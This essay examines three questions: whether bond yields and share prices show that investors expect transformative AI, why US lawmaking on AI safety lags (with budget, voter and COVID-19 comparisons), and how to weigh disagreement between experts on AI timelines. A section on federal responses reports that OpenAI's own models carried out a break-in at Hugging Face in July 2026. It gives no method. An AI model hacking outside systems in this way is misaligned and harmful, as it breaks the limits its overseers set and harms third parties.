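AI news doesn't seem to have caused the rise in the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up its movements in the three-day periods around the release of important AI models and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government finances explained about a fifth of the rise and Federal Reserve meetings explained none, so they call the rise a puzzle. Their method would miss investors who gradually changed their minds on other days, for example as they watched AI companies' revenue grow.

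In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) makes a more modest comparison, with the productivity boom that began in the 1990s. For about eight years, output per hour grew by 3.6% a year instead of 1.7%. Klein argued in August that, judging by that boom, real interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting another lasting boom.

Investors have almost certainly heard the argument that AI will raise interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in 2026 that he had modestly raised his long-term rate estimate because of higher productivity. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will lower inflation and leave room for lower rates. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by PIMCO, one of the largest bond investors, disputes the view that AI will raise neutral rates.

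### Bond yields around new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that bond yields fell when companies released impressive AI models. (A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid, so the yield falls when the price rises.) If the releases had raised expectations of growth, yields should have risen.

A July 2026 update to a paper by Andrews and Farboodi covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They began falling before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. The earlier version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, also found a fall in yields.

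Chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Andrews and Farboodi compared the releases with randomly chosen dates in the same years. Allowing for the number of bonds they tested, they found that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time over the 30 days on either side. A second test, which made different assumptions and had to leave out the most recent releases, gave 8% and 15%.

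Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus to separate good news from bad. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 where it moved earlier. This makes it more likely that the releases themselves moved yields, but it is odd that disappointing models didn't push yields up. They suggest that even those releases weren't bad news overall, since Metaculus forecasters generally did not become less confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

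The Ramsey rule gives a strange explanation for the fall. With σ set to 2, it implies that the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions add up to 1.47 points, most of the 1.8% growth that Chow and colleagues assume for a world without transformative AI.

Alternatively, each release could have lowered the yearly probability that investors gave to extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points. Over all 30 releases, that adds up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.93%, or about 26% over a decade. It is hard to believe that they once thought this and changed their minds because the models were so good. Andrews and Farboodi also found the figures surprisingly large and considered other explanations.

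### When only some people get rich

One of them is that most of the gains will go to people who don't buy government bonds. Suppose Nora keeps her savings in bonds and expects AI to shrink her income, and her consumption to fall by 2% a year as a result. With the numbers from the earlier example, she would lend at a real interest rate of −1% (1% − 2%). Someone who owns shares in AI companies and expects her consumption to grow by 30% a year would want 31% to lend. If that shareholder keeps her shares and leaves the bond market to people like Nora, interest rates can fall even though the economy is about to boom.

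In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Maresca therefore warns against using bond yields to measure whether investors expect transformative AI.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They replied that wealthy people's decisions count for more in financial markets, so if a small elite expects to become extremely rich and wants to spend some of that money now, interest rates should rise. If these future winners can borrow against their expected gains, they will compete to borrow Nora's savings until she gets a much better rate. If they can't, or would rather not, her fear of losing income may affect rates more than their optimism. Chow and colleagues also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year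 without most people benefiting, but Maresca's 11% is much less extreme.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, gives weak evidence for unequal gains. According to Andrews and Farboodi, he found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which their developers keep to themselves, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely. But the two kinds of model differ in many other ways, and there have been few major releases of either.

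Yields could also fall because AI news makes shareholders richer, and rich people save more of what they gain. They may put some of the money into government bonds, which pushes bond prices up and yields down. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig and two colleagues question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. They suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should fall when a new AI model comes out, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

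Uncertainty could also keep interest rates from rising when people expect faster growth, because people save more when the future is harder to predict. If average growth doubled from 2% to 4%, the Ramsey rule would add two points to the rate. But in a standard extension of the rule, a standard deviation of 20 points in yearly growth would cancel that increase. That would be an enormous amount of uncertainty, and Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty played very little part in the falls around releases.

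Faster growth also might not make money less valuable to people. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things. Chow and colleagues concede that rates might not rise if growth consists largely of new products. If AI companies invented a treatment that added 30 healthy years to people's lives, even people much richer than they are today might badly want more money to pay for it, which would give them a good reason to save.

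### Betting on a catastrophe

Chow and colleagues suggest that investors who are convinced the market is wrong about AI bet on rising interest rates. If long-term real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a corresponding profit. They estimate that $1 trillion is at stake in US government bonds alone, and doubt that professional investors would leave so much money unclaimed.

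Lithium producers' share prices rose by 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, before the public knew that the bombs used lithium. This has been cited as an example of how good markets can be at finding things out. But some people already knew about the lithium, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive, including the staff of AI companies, so traders have no secret to uncover.

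The bet also pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings, so it never pays if AI kills everyone without warning. An investor who expects that outcome can still borrow and spend the money now, but most people can't borrow large sums at the rate the government pays. An investor who correctly predicts AGI in 2035 may also run out of money in 2030 if interest rates fall first.

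Making money by betting against long-term bonds wouldn't prove an investor right about AI. The 30-year real rate rose by about 1.15 points between the end of 2022 and March 2026, so someone who bet against a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would have gained roughly 23% before costs. Christensen and Rudebusch's results suggest that AI news had little to do with the rise.

### Share prices and data centers

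High share prices seem to show that investors believe in AI. But faster growth doesn't necessarily make shares more valuable, because it also raises the interest rate that investors could earn elsewhere. A simple formula values a share at next year's dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth of dividends. In the earlier example, 2% growth came with an interest rate of 3%, so the gap was one point and the share was worth 100 times its dividend. With 30% growth and a rate of 31%, the gap is still one point and the share is still worth 100 times its dividend. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction to the first case widens the gap to two points and halves the price. (Real shares sell for much less than 100 times their dividends, partly because the example leaves out ordinary risk.)

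Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement around model releases in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI companies use.

Differences between companies' share prices may show more about whether investors expect AGI than the market as a whole does. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if investors expected AGI, they would pay more for companies that own it or supply what it needs, and less for companies it could replace, such as those whose main asset is a well-trained workforce. High share prices for chipmakers alone are weak evidence that investors expect AGI, since Nvidia can make large profits from AI that never gets close to AGI.

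In February 2026, the research firm Citrini published an essay written as if from June 2028, in which AI had replaced so many white-collar workers that consumer spending collapsed. The stock market fell at about the same time. Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look, though his interviewer, David Beckworth, said only that markets had "allegedly" responded to the essay.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use spending on data centers to infer how much economic growth technology companies expect. They report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In their model, spending on this scale implies that the companies expect high growth,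 but with great uncertainty.

A company can have good reason to invest this much without thinking a boom is likely. If a $100 billion investment would return $400 billion in a boom and nothing otherwise, it is worth making whenever the probability of a boom is above 25%. The boom could also fall far short of 30% growth. Halperin thinks a boom like the late 1990s is quite plausible, with AI companies earning a lot of money but no industrial revolution for another 20 years.

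The spending also mainly reflects what a few executives believe, even when others provide the money. Halperin mentioned that Meta had recently borrowed about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta's managers may be counting on transformative AI, but the bondholders will get the same fixed interest whether or not it arrives, as long as Meta can pay.

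## Why governments respond late

Governments act on forecasts more slowly than investors, who can trade the same day, because hundreds of people must first agree and most of them are busy with other issues. In early December 2026, four years after ChatGPT came out, the United States still had no federal law setting safety rules for the most advanced AI models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that members of Congress had not yet agreed on even the core ideas for such a law, although Democrats and some Republicans wanted one.

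### Plenty of warnings, little attention

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that politicians have more information than they can attend to. Interest groups, think tanks and agencies keep supplying it because if they stay quiet, politicians will hear from their rivals instead. A legislature can deal with only a few issues at a time, so the others wait.

Government officials follow a few signals and neglect the rest until they no longer can. For example, American policy makers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but they treated it as irrelevant until the press published photographs of the abuse. An ideal government would instead weigh every signal by its reliability and relevance, add them up, and adjust its policies whenever the total changed.

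Reaching agreement also takes effort, which delays action further. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year, but changing the law takes so much effort that legislators act only when the law is five units behind. They do nothing for four years and then make five years' worth of changes at once. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern of long calm and sudden change punctuated equilibrium. They think governments may even overshoot, because once an issue has everyone's attention, politicians who might have blocked a small change can join in demanding a large one.

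Delay does more harm when the problem grows quickly. If AI time horizons double every six months, a law written for today's models that takes effect in two years will apply to models with horizons 16 times as long.

Jones and Baumgartner's main evidence comes from US federal budgets between 1947 and 2003. They collected the yearly inflation-adjusted percentage changes in many spending categories. If officials had responded in proportion to many separate signals, the changes should have formed a bell curve, because the sum of many independent influences usually does. Instead, there were more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would produce, and fewer moderate ones.

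They then simulated both kinds of government. When they gave five random signals equal weight, the results had a kurtosis of 2.94. Kurtosis measures how common extreme values are, and it is 3 for a bell curve. When they gave one signal 80% of the weight, the kurtosis rose to 5.65, and the results looked more like the real budgets.

However, the budget data don't prove the theory, though they fit it, because a government that ignores nothing could produce the same pattern of budget changes. Jones and Baumgartner had to pool different programs because each one had too few years of data. If the yearly changes in every program followed a bell curve, but half the programs had a standard deviation of 5% and the other half 50%, the pooled changes would have a kurtosis of about 5.9. A war can also move many signals at once, in which case large budget changes might be proportionate.

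*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) gives more direct evidence by comparing stages of lawmaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. It found more friction at later stages. That makes sense, since one politician can ask a question or introduce a bill, but passing a law takes a majority and often the consent of another chamber or a president.

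Politicians' attention to AI can rise very quickly without producing many laws, as it did in the United States in 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that members of Congress proposed 88 AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, but enacted only 14. Most bills on any subject fail, so these numbers aren't evidence of unusual resistance to regulating AI.

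### Who pays and who has to prove harm

A rule can also stall because the people who would pay for it are better organized than the people who would benefit. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in 1965. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and be worth $50 to each of 300 million Americans. The country would gain $10 billion overall. But each company would have reason to spend up to $1 billion to stop the rule, while a citizen who cared only about her own $50 would have little reason to spend even an afternoon supporting it.

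Lobbying explains less about AI than about most industries, because AI companies and their investors have funded both sides of the debate over oversight. Many industry leaders also said in the fall that governments could help supervise AI development, though AP notes that it is unclear how much oversight they would accept. Lobbying also isn't the only reason for President Trump's opposition. He sees AI as critical to competition with other countries and as an engine of the American stock market, where millions of people hold their retirement savings.

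Some of the organized interests are inside Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January 2027, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the midterms, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the panel to protect their own committees' authority. A few powerful members would lose influence to such a panel, while any benefit from better lawmaking would be spread across the country.

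Supporters of new rules also face demands for proof of harm. Companies can sell most products until somebody shows that they are harmful, though medicines are an exception. No AI catastrophe has happened, so people who worry about one have to rely on forecasts, laboratory tests and smaller incidents as evidence.

Even a bill meant to prevent catastrophe can require the government to show that a danger is imminent before acting. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of an advanced model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A secretary who suspected a serious danger but couldn't show that it was imminent could not use this power. But the bill would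 also make developers report incidents and submit to independent audits, which would at least give officials better evidence.

Officials also have to understand the evidence. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and 504 a year later. When asked whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, 52% said no and 30% said yes. Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to have to make AI policy in the next few years. By 2026, dozens of communities were voting on data centers, though officials surveyed in 2022 may not have considered these part of AI policy.

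### Votes for relief but not for preparation

Voters may give politicians little reason to prevent disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation, such as flood control. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

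Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, that is roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparation.

Preparation was much the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $7 is uncertain. Their margin of error implies anything from about $1.60 to $13, but even $1.60 is more than the dollar it cost. By their central estimate, a president who moved $27,000 from relief to preparation would prevent about $200,000 of damage in one cycle and lose a vote. (The next dollar might achieve less than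 the average one, because governments may already have funded the most urgent projects.)

Voters didn't reward preparation even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. This counts against the explanations that voters have short memories, or that flood defenses prove their worth only after the president who paid for them has left office. Relief won extra votes when the money was paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but spending that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes.

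If voters treat AI the same way, a politician who sends checks to people who have lost their jobs to AI can expect more gratitude than one who makes companies audit their models. Voters don't receive money from an audit, and if it prevents a disaster, they may never find out.

But voters may want preparation more than politicians think. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded that legislators underrate this interest and could improve their chances of reelection by supporting preparation. This doesn't have to contradict Healy and Malhotra, because voters can favor flood defenses and still not notice which politician paid for them. Support for AI safety rules may be similar. Large majorities tell pollsters they want such rules, and more than half of voters called AI and data centers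 a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but hardly any called them the most important factor. A politician who wanted credit for AI safety rules would have to make sure people heard about them.

### What followed the Hugging Face attack

A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible event that makes a problem harder to ignore, can quickly move an issue up the agenda after years of neglect. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had some of the right features. It had a known victim, OpenAI's own models carried it out, and it was something people had been warned about that had sounded like science fiction. But nobody died, and most people's lives went on as before.

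Congress did begin paying more attention to AI. Two months after the attack, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate it, though perhaps not quickly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But with the midterms seven weeks away, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the time to act before them had essentially run out. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also cited Trump's opposition and the lack of consensus as obstacles.

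The federal government took several steps on AI between the attack and early December, but the only binding one listed here was about China's access to chips.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence | None unless it passes | Crowell & Moring |
| September 29 | Trump and six company heads sign an accord on AI safety | Voluntary | AP |
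| November | House members from both parties form a caucus on AI safety and innovation | Cannot make rules itself | Lau and colleagues |
| November 9 | The Senate votes 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and the energy costs of data centers | None until it passes | Crowell & Moring |
| November 16 | The Commerce Department tightens its rules on Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad | Binding | Lau and colleagues |

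The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and it leaves room for later regulation. It could make a difference, because a company that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment and gives its critics an argument for a law. But a company that finds an audit too expensive, or doesn't like the result, can stop the audits. Trump has described his preferred approach as "self-policing".

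Congress had not required companies to report incidents, submit to independent evaluation or keep a way to shut down their systems, all of which AP lists among the leading proposals. It also had not decided whether federal rules should override state rules.

Several proposals are closely related to the attack. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for using agents securely. But not every bill in Congress is a response to the attack, since Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, a month before it. The attack also wasn't the only influence on what happened in September, because the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown that month.

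The US government responded faster to a scandal about the chipmaker Nvidia. On October 29, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Commerce Department's new rule came less than three weeks later, though officials may already have been working on it. House leaders from both parties then supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

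Officials could act more easily on Nvidia's chips than on OpenAI's agents. The Commerce Department already had legal power over exports, members of Congress had several export bills ready, and politicians in both parties were used to treating China as a threat. Officials who wanted to prevent another Hugging Face attack had no similar set of federal rules to tighten. A shocking event can make an issue a priority, but how quickly the government responds also depends on what laws and proposals already exist.

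### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they can't pass AI safety rules alone. They will have 56 senators, and most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

This gives them a reason to write a bill that Trump might sign. In March the White House had asked Congress for laws to protect children, prevent electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. A law limited to those subjects would leave out most of what AI researchers fear. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's list, but may struggle to convince their own voters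 that the result addresses all of those voters' concerns.

Some Democrats are going the other way. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement and to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues note that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would do more to address a rapid acceleration in AI research, but each Republican vote it loses would make a veto harder to override.

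### State laws and Europe's delay

Illinois, New York and California passed AI laws while Congress was still debating. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It passed before the Hugging Face attack, so legislators don't always wait for a disaster or even a focusing event.

States can move faster partly because a single party often controls both the legislature and the governor's office, which removes many of the obstacles that bills face in Washington. After the midterms, Democrats gained that kind of control in six more states. State laws can also push Congress to act, because companies that face different rules in every state have more reason to accept a federal law, particularly one that replaces the state rules. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that state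 laws and greater public interest had made her more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year earlier.

The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, and later postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems. If scarce attention were the main obstacle, passing the law should have been the hard part. Organized interests may explain the delay better. Once a law has a starting date, the companies that must comply know what it will cost them, while most of the public has moved on to other issues. There may also be good practical reasons for a delay, for example if companies don't yet have the technical standards they need to comply.

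The postponement is weak evidence about how Europe treats catastrophic risk, because the high-risk duties mainly cover uses such as hiring and education. A bank may get more time to check its lending software for discrimination, but that has little to do with whether an AI developer could lose control of a model.

### The early weeks of COVID-19

Governments responded to COVID-19 slowly at first, then suddenly and on a large scale. American health officials confirmed the country's first case in January 2020, but Trump didn't declare a national emergency until March 13, more than seven weeks later. Two weeks after that, he signed a relief law worth about $2 trillion, which included payments of up to $1,200 for most adults. This delay followed by a large response is much what Jones and Baumgartner would predict. The payments were also the kind of relief that won votes in the counties Healy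 and Malhotra studied.

Officials in March 2020 also had advantages that officials dealing with AI lack. They could see cases rise every day and hospitals in Italy fill up, and they already had emergency powers and public health agencies. No daily count shows how close AI is to causing a catastrophe. More than four months after the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress could still reasonably disagree about whether it was the first case of something much worse or an unusual accident that better security would prevent.

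### The argument that regulation will follow

Matthew Barnett, who researches AI forecasting, argued in late 2023 that people worried about AI were wrong to assume that society would ignore the danger. He expected governments to adopt broad safety rules as companies released more powerful systems, and to tighten those rules as capabilities grew.

He gave several reasons. People often think ahead, listen to experts, and care about not being killed. AI would also improve visibly over years rather than go from harmless to all-powerful overnight, so researchers would have time to demonstrate dangers and officials would have time to learn about them. As evidence, he pointed to responses that came while AI was still fairly harmless: President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the British government's AI safety summit, an open statement in which leading AI scientists warned of extinction, and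 wide media coverage of new language models.

The change in local officials' opinions supports his argument. In Hatz and colleagues' surveys, the share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT may not have caused all of this change, but the change came just as AI became much more visible. The state laws, the number of bills in Congress and the calls for regulation from inside the industry also fit his argument much better than the idea that nobody would pay attention.

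Binding federal rules have not followed, though. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with a law. Meanwhile, the time horizons of leading models grew about 200-fold in the three years to February 2026. If regulation tightened steadily as capabilities grew, there would be more of it by now.

Barnett could still be right. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models, such as testing them in simulations. Eight years remain, and the new Congress will have more members who want strict rules. But the record so far counts against the gradual path he described. It looks more like the start of Jones and Baumgartner's pattern, with pressure building while the law stays the same, although nobody can tell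 whether a sudden change will follow.

Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns to halt the development of frontier AI, told AP that once opposition to regulation breaks, "it's going to break dramatically". He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, members of Congress may have only weeks to write the rules. They would probably start with the bills already in circulation, whether or not those bills are any good. Barnett worried less that governments would ignore AI than that they would hastily pass badly designed rules.

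## Whether expert disagreement justifies disbelief

Members of Congress, or anyone else who would rather wait, can say that even the experts disagree about AI. In November 2026 some prominent researchers warned that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, might be about a year away, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI around 2050. Even if this disagreement means that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, it doesn't justify carrying on as if AGI weren't coming, because nobody could then be sure that it is far away.

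### Choosing between experts

Nora, the payroll accountant, can't check a forecaster's model of AI progress. On most technical questions she can defer to experts when they agree, but when they disagree she has to choose between them without understanding the subject well enough to judge their arguments. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a novice can still look at how many other experts support each view, each expert's credentials, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right.

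Philosophers also debate what two equally capable people should do when they disagree. In David Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates that they owe $43 each while the other calculates $45. On the conciliatory view, both should become much less sure of their answer, even the one who got it right. On the "steadfast" view, the friend who got it right may stick to her answer. Nora hasn't worked out an answer of her own, so giving equally credible experts equal weight is a reasonable place for her to start.

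Suppose one group of experts gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 5%. Someone who finds the groups equally credible should estimate 27.5%, and someone who trusts the skeptical group nine times as much should estimate 9.5%. Any weighted average falls between 5% and 50%, so the disagreement can't justify near-certainty in either direction.

Some statisticians prefer to combine two forecasts by multiplying their odds and taking the square root, rather than by averaging the probabilities. Here the odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 19, which gives about 1 to 4.4, or 19%. That is lower than the plain average of 27.5%, but still far from zero.

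Whichever method she uses, Nora should combine probabilities rather than dates. If one expert is sure the event will happen in 2030 and another is sure it will happen in 2070, averaging their dates gives 2050, a year both experts rule out.

Some evidence suggests that combining forecasts improves accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. The median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

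Nora would still face uncertainty if she picked one expert to trust. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of AI researchers thought human-level machines were more likely to have good results than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely bad.

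### When averaging misleads

Averaging forecasts can count the same argument several times. If five forecasters give 50% and one gives 5%, the average is 42.5%. But if all five got their figure by extending METR's time horizons, the six forecasts rest on only two arguments, and 27.5% is probably a better estimate.

The AI Futures Project's model originally relied on METR's time horizons. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the other on those companies' revenue. They did so partly because people strongly disagree about whether growth in time horizons will accelerate, and the answer can greatly change the forecast.

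Many of the most alarmed forecasters also know each other well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three of them, including Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and her husband, Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Either may be right, but Nora should not treat their opinions as fully independent.

Some disagreements are about definitions. If one group is forecasting AI that can do office work and another is forecasting machines that can do every job, including plumbing, the same person could give the first a 50% chance and the second 5%. The average, 27.5%, would not be a forecast of either. The AI Impacts surveys may have a similar problem, since researchers' dates for automating every task and for automating every occupation are decades apart.

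Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, found that this gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, he suspects that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. In all three surveys up to 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those with one from North America. A survey of thousands of AI researchers is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests.

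Nora could give better forecasters more weight if she knew who they were. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the settled questions, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. She can't use those results to decide whom to believe about extinction, but forecasters' records can show how far off they tend to be, and in which direction.

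### Predictions that came too early

AI researchers have been too optimistic since the field began. In the 1955 proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence", the field's founders thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves.

Self-driving cars are a more recent case. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a skeptical post from late 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Elon Musk had predicted for about seven years running that Teslas would drive themselves within about a year. Waymo and some other companies now carry passengers in driverless taxis, so the technology was possible but took longer than predicted.

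In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals were still training radiologists. Hinton was thinking about how well software would read scans, but radiologists do other work too, and hospitals don't replace staff as soon as a program does well on a test.

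Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar mistake in March 2025, when he predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September. When September came, he said this was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, then clarified that he meant many teams, not all.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made unusually precise predictions, so people can measure how wrong it was. It described AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the figures it had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model got 74.5%. It had slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

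Forecasters may be lenient when they grade themselves, but these forecasters chose the less flattering average. They averaged by category because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a higher score, 75%.

Being wrong by a third about the pace doesn't change the date very much. The scenario placed the move to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or roughly the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The group thought slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it by up to another year.

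Its forecasts have since moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, the group considered 2027 the single most likely year, though its median dates were already later. Around the turn of the year, it expected AI to program on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. By November 2026 it again thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but when their dates move by several years within one year, no single date deserves much confidence.

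A footnote in the Effective Altruism Forum post jokingly extrapolates from the Metaculus median for AGI, which slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. If the median kept slipping by three years every year, it would reach 2057 by 2033. The post calls this reasoning ridiculous, and by March 2026 the median had moved slightly earlier.

### Predictions that came too late

Forecasters have also badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given an average chance of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. These four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably have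 got all four wrong.

The same people expected too much of climate technology. For example, the median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So they weren't simply pessimistic about new technology.

Experts made the same error about AI in a newer survey. In late 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but by less than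 the percentages suggest.

That panel's median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of hard questions in mathematics. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* (November 2026) that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. Anthropic had since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If mathematicians accept the proof, AI will have done this 14 years before the forecast's 2040 date.

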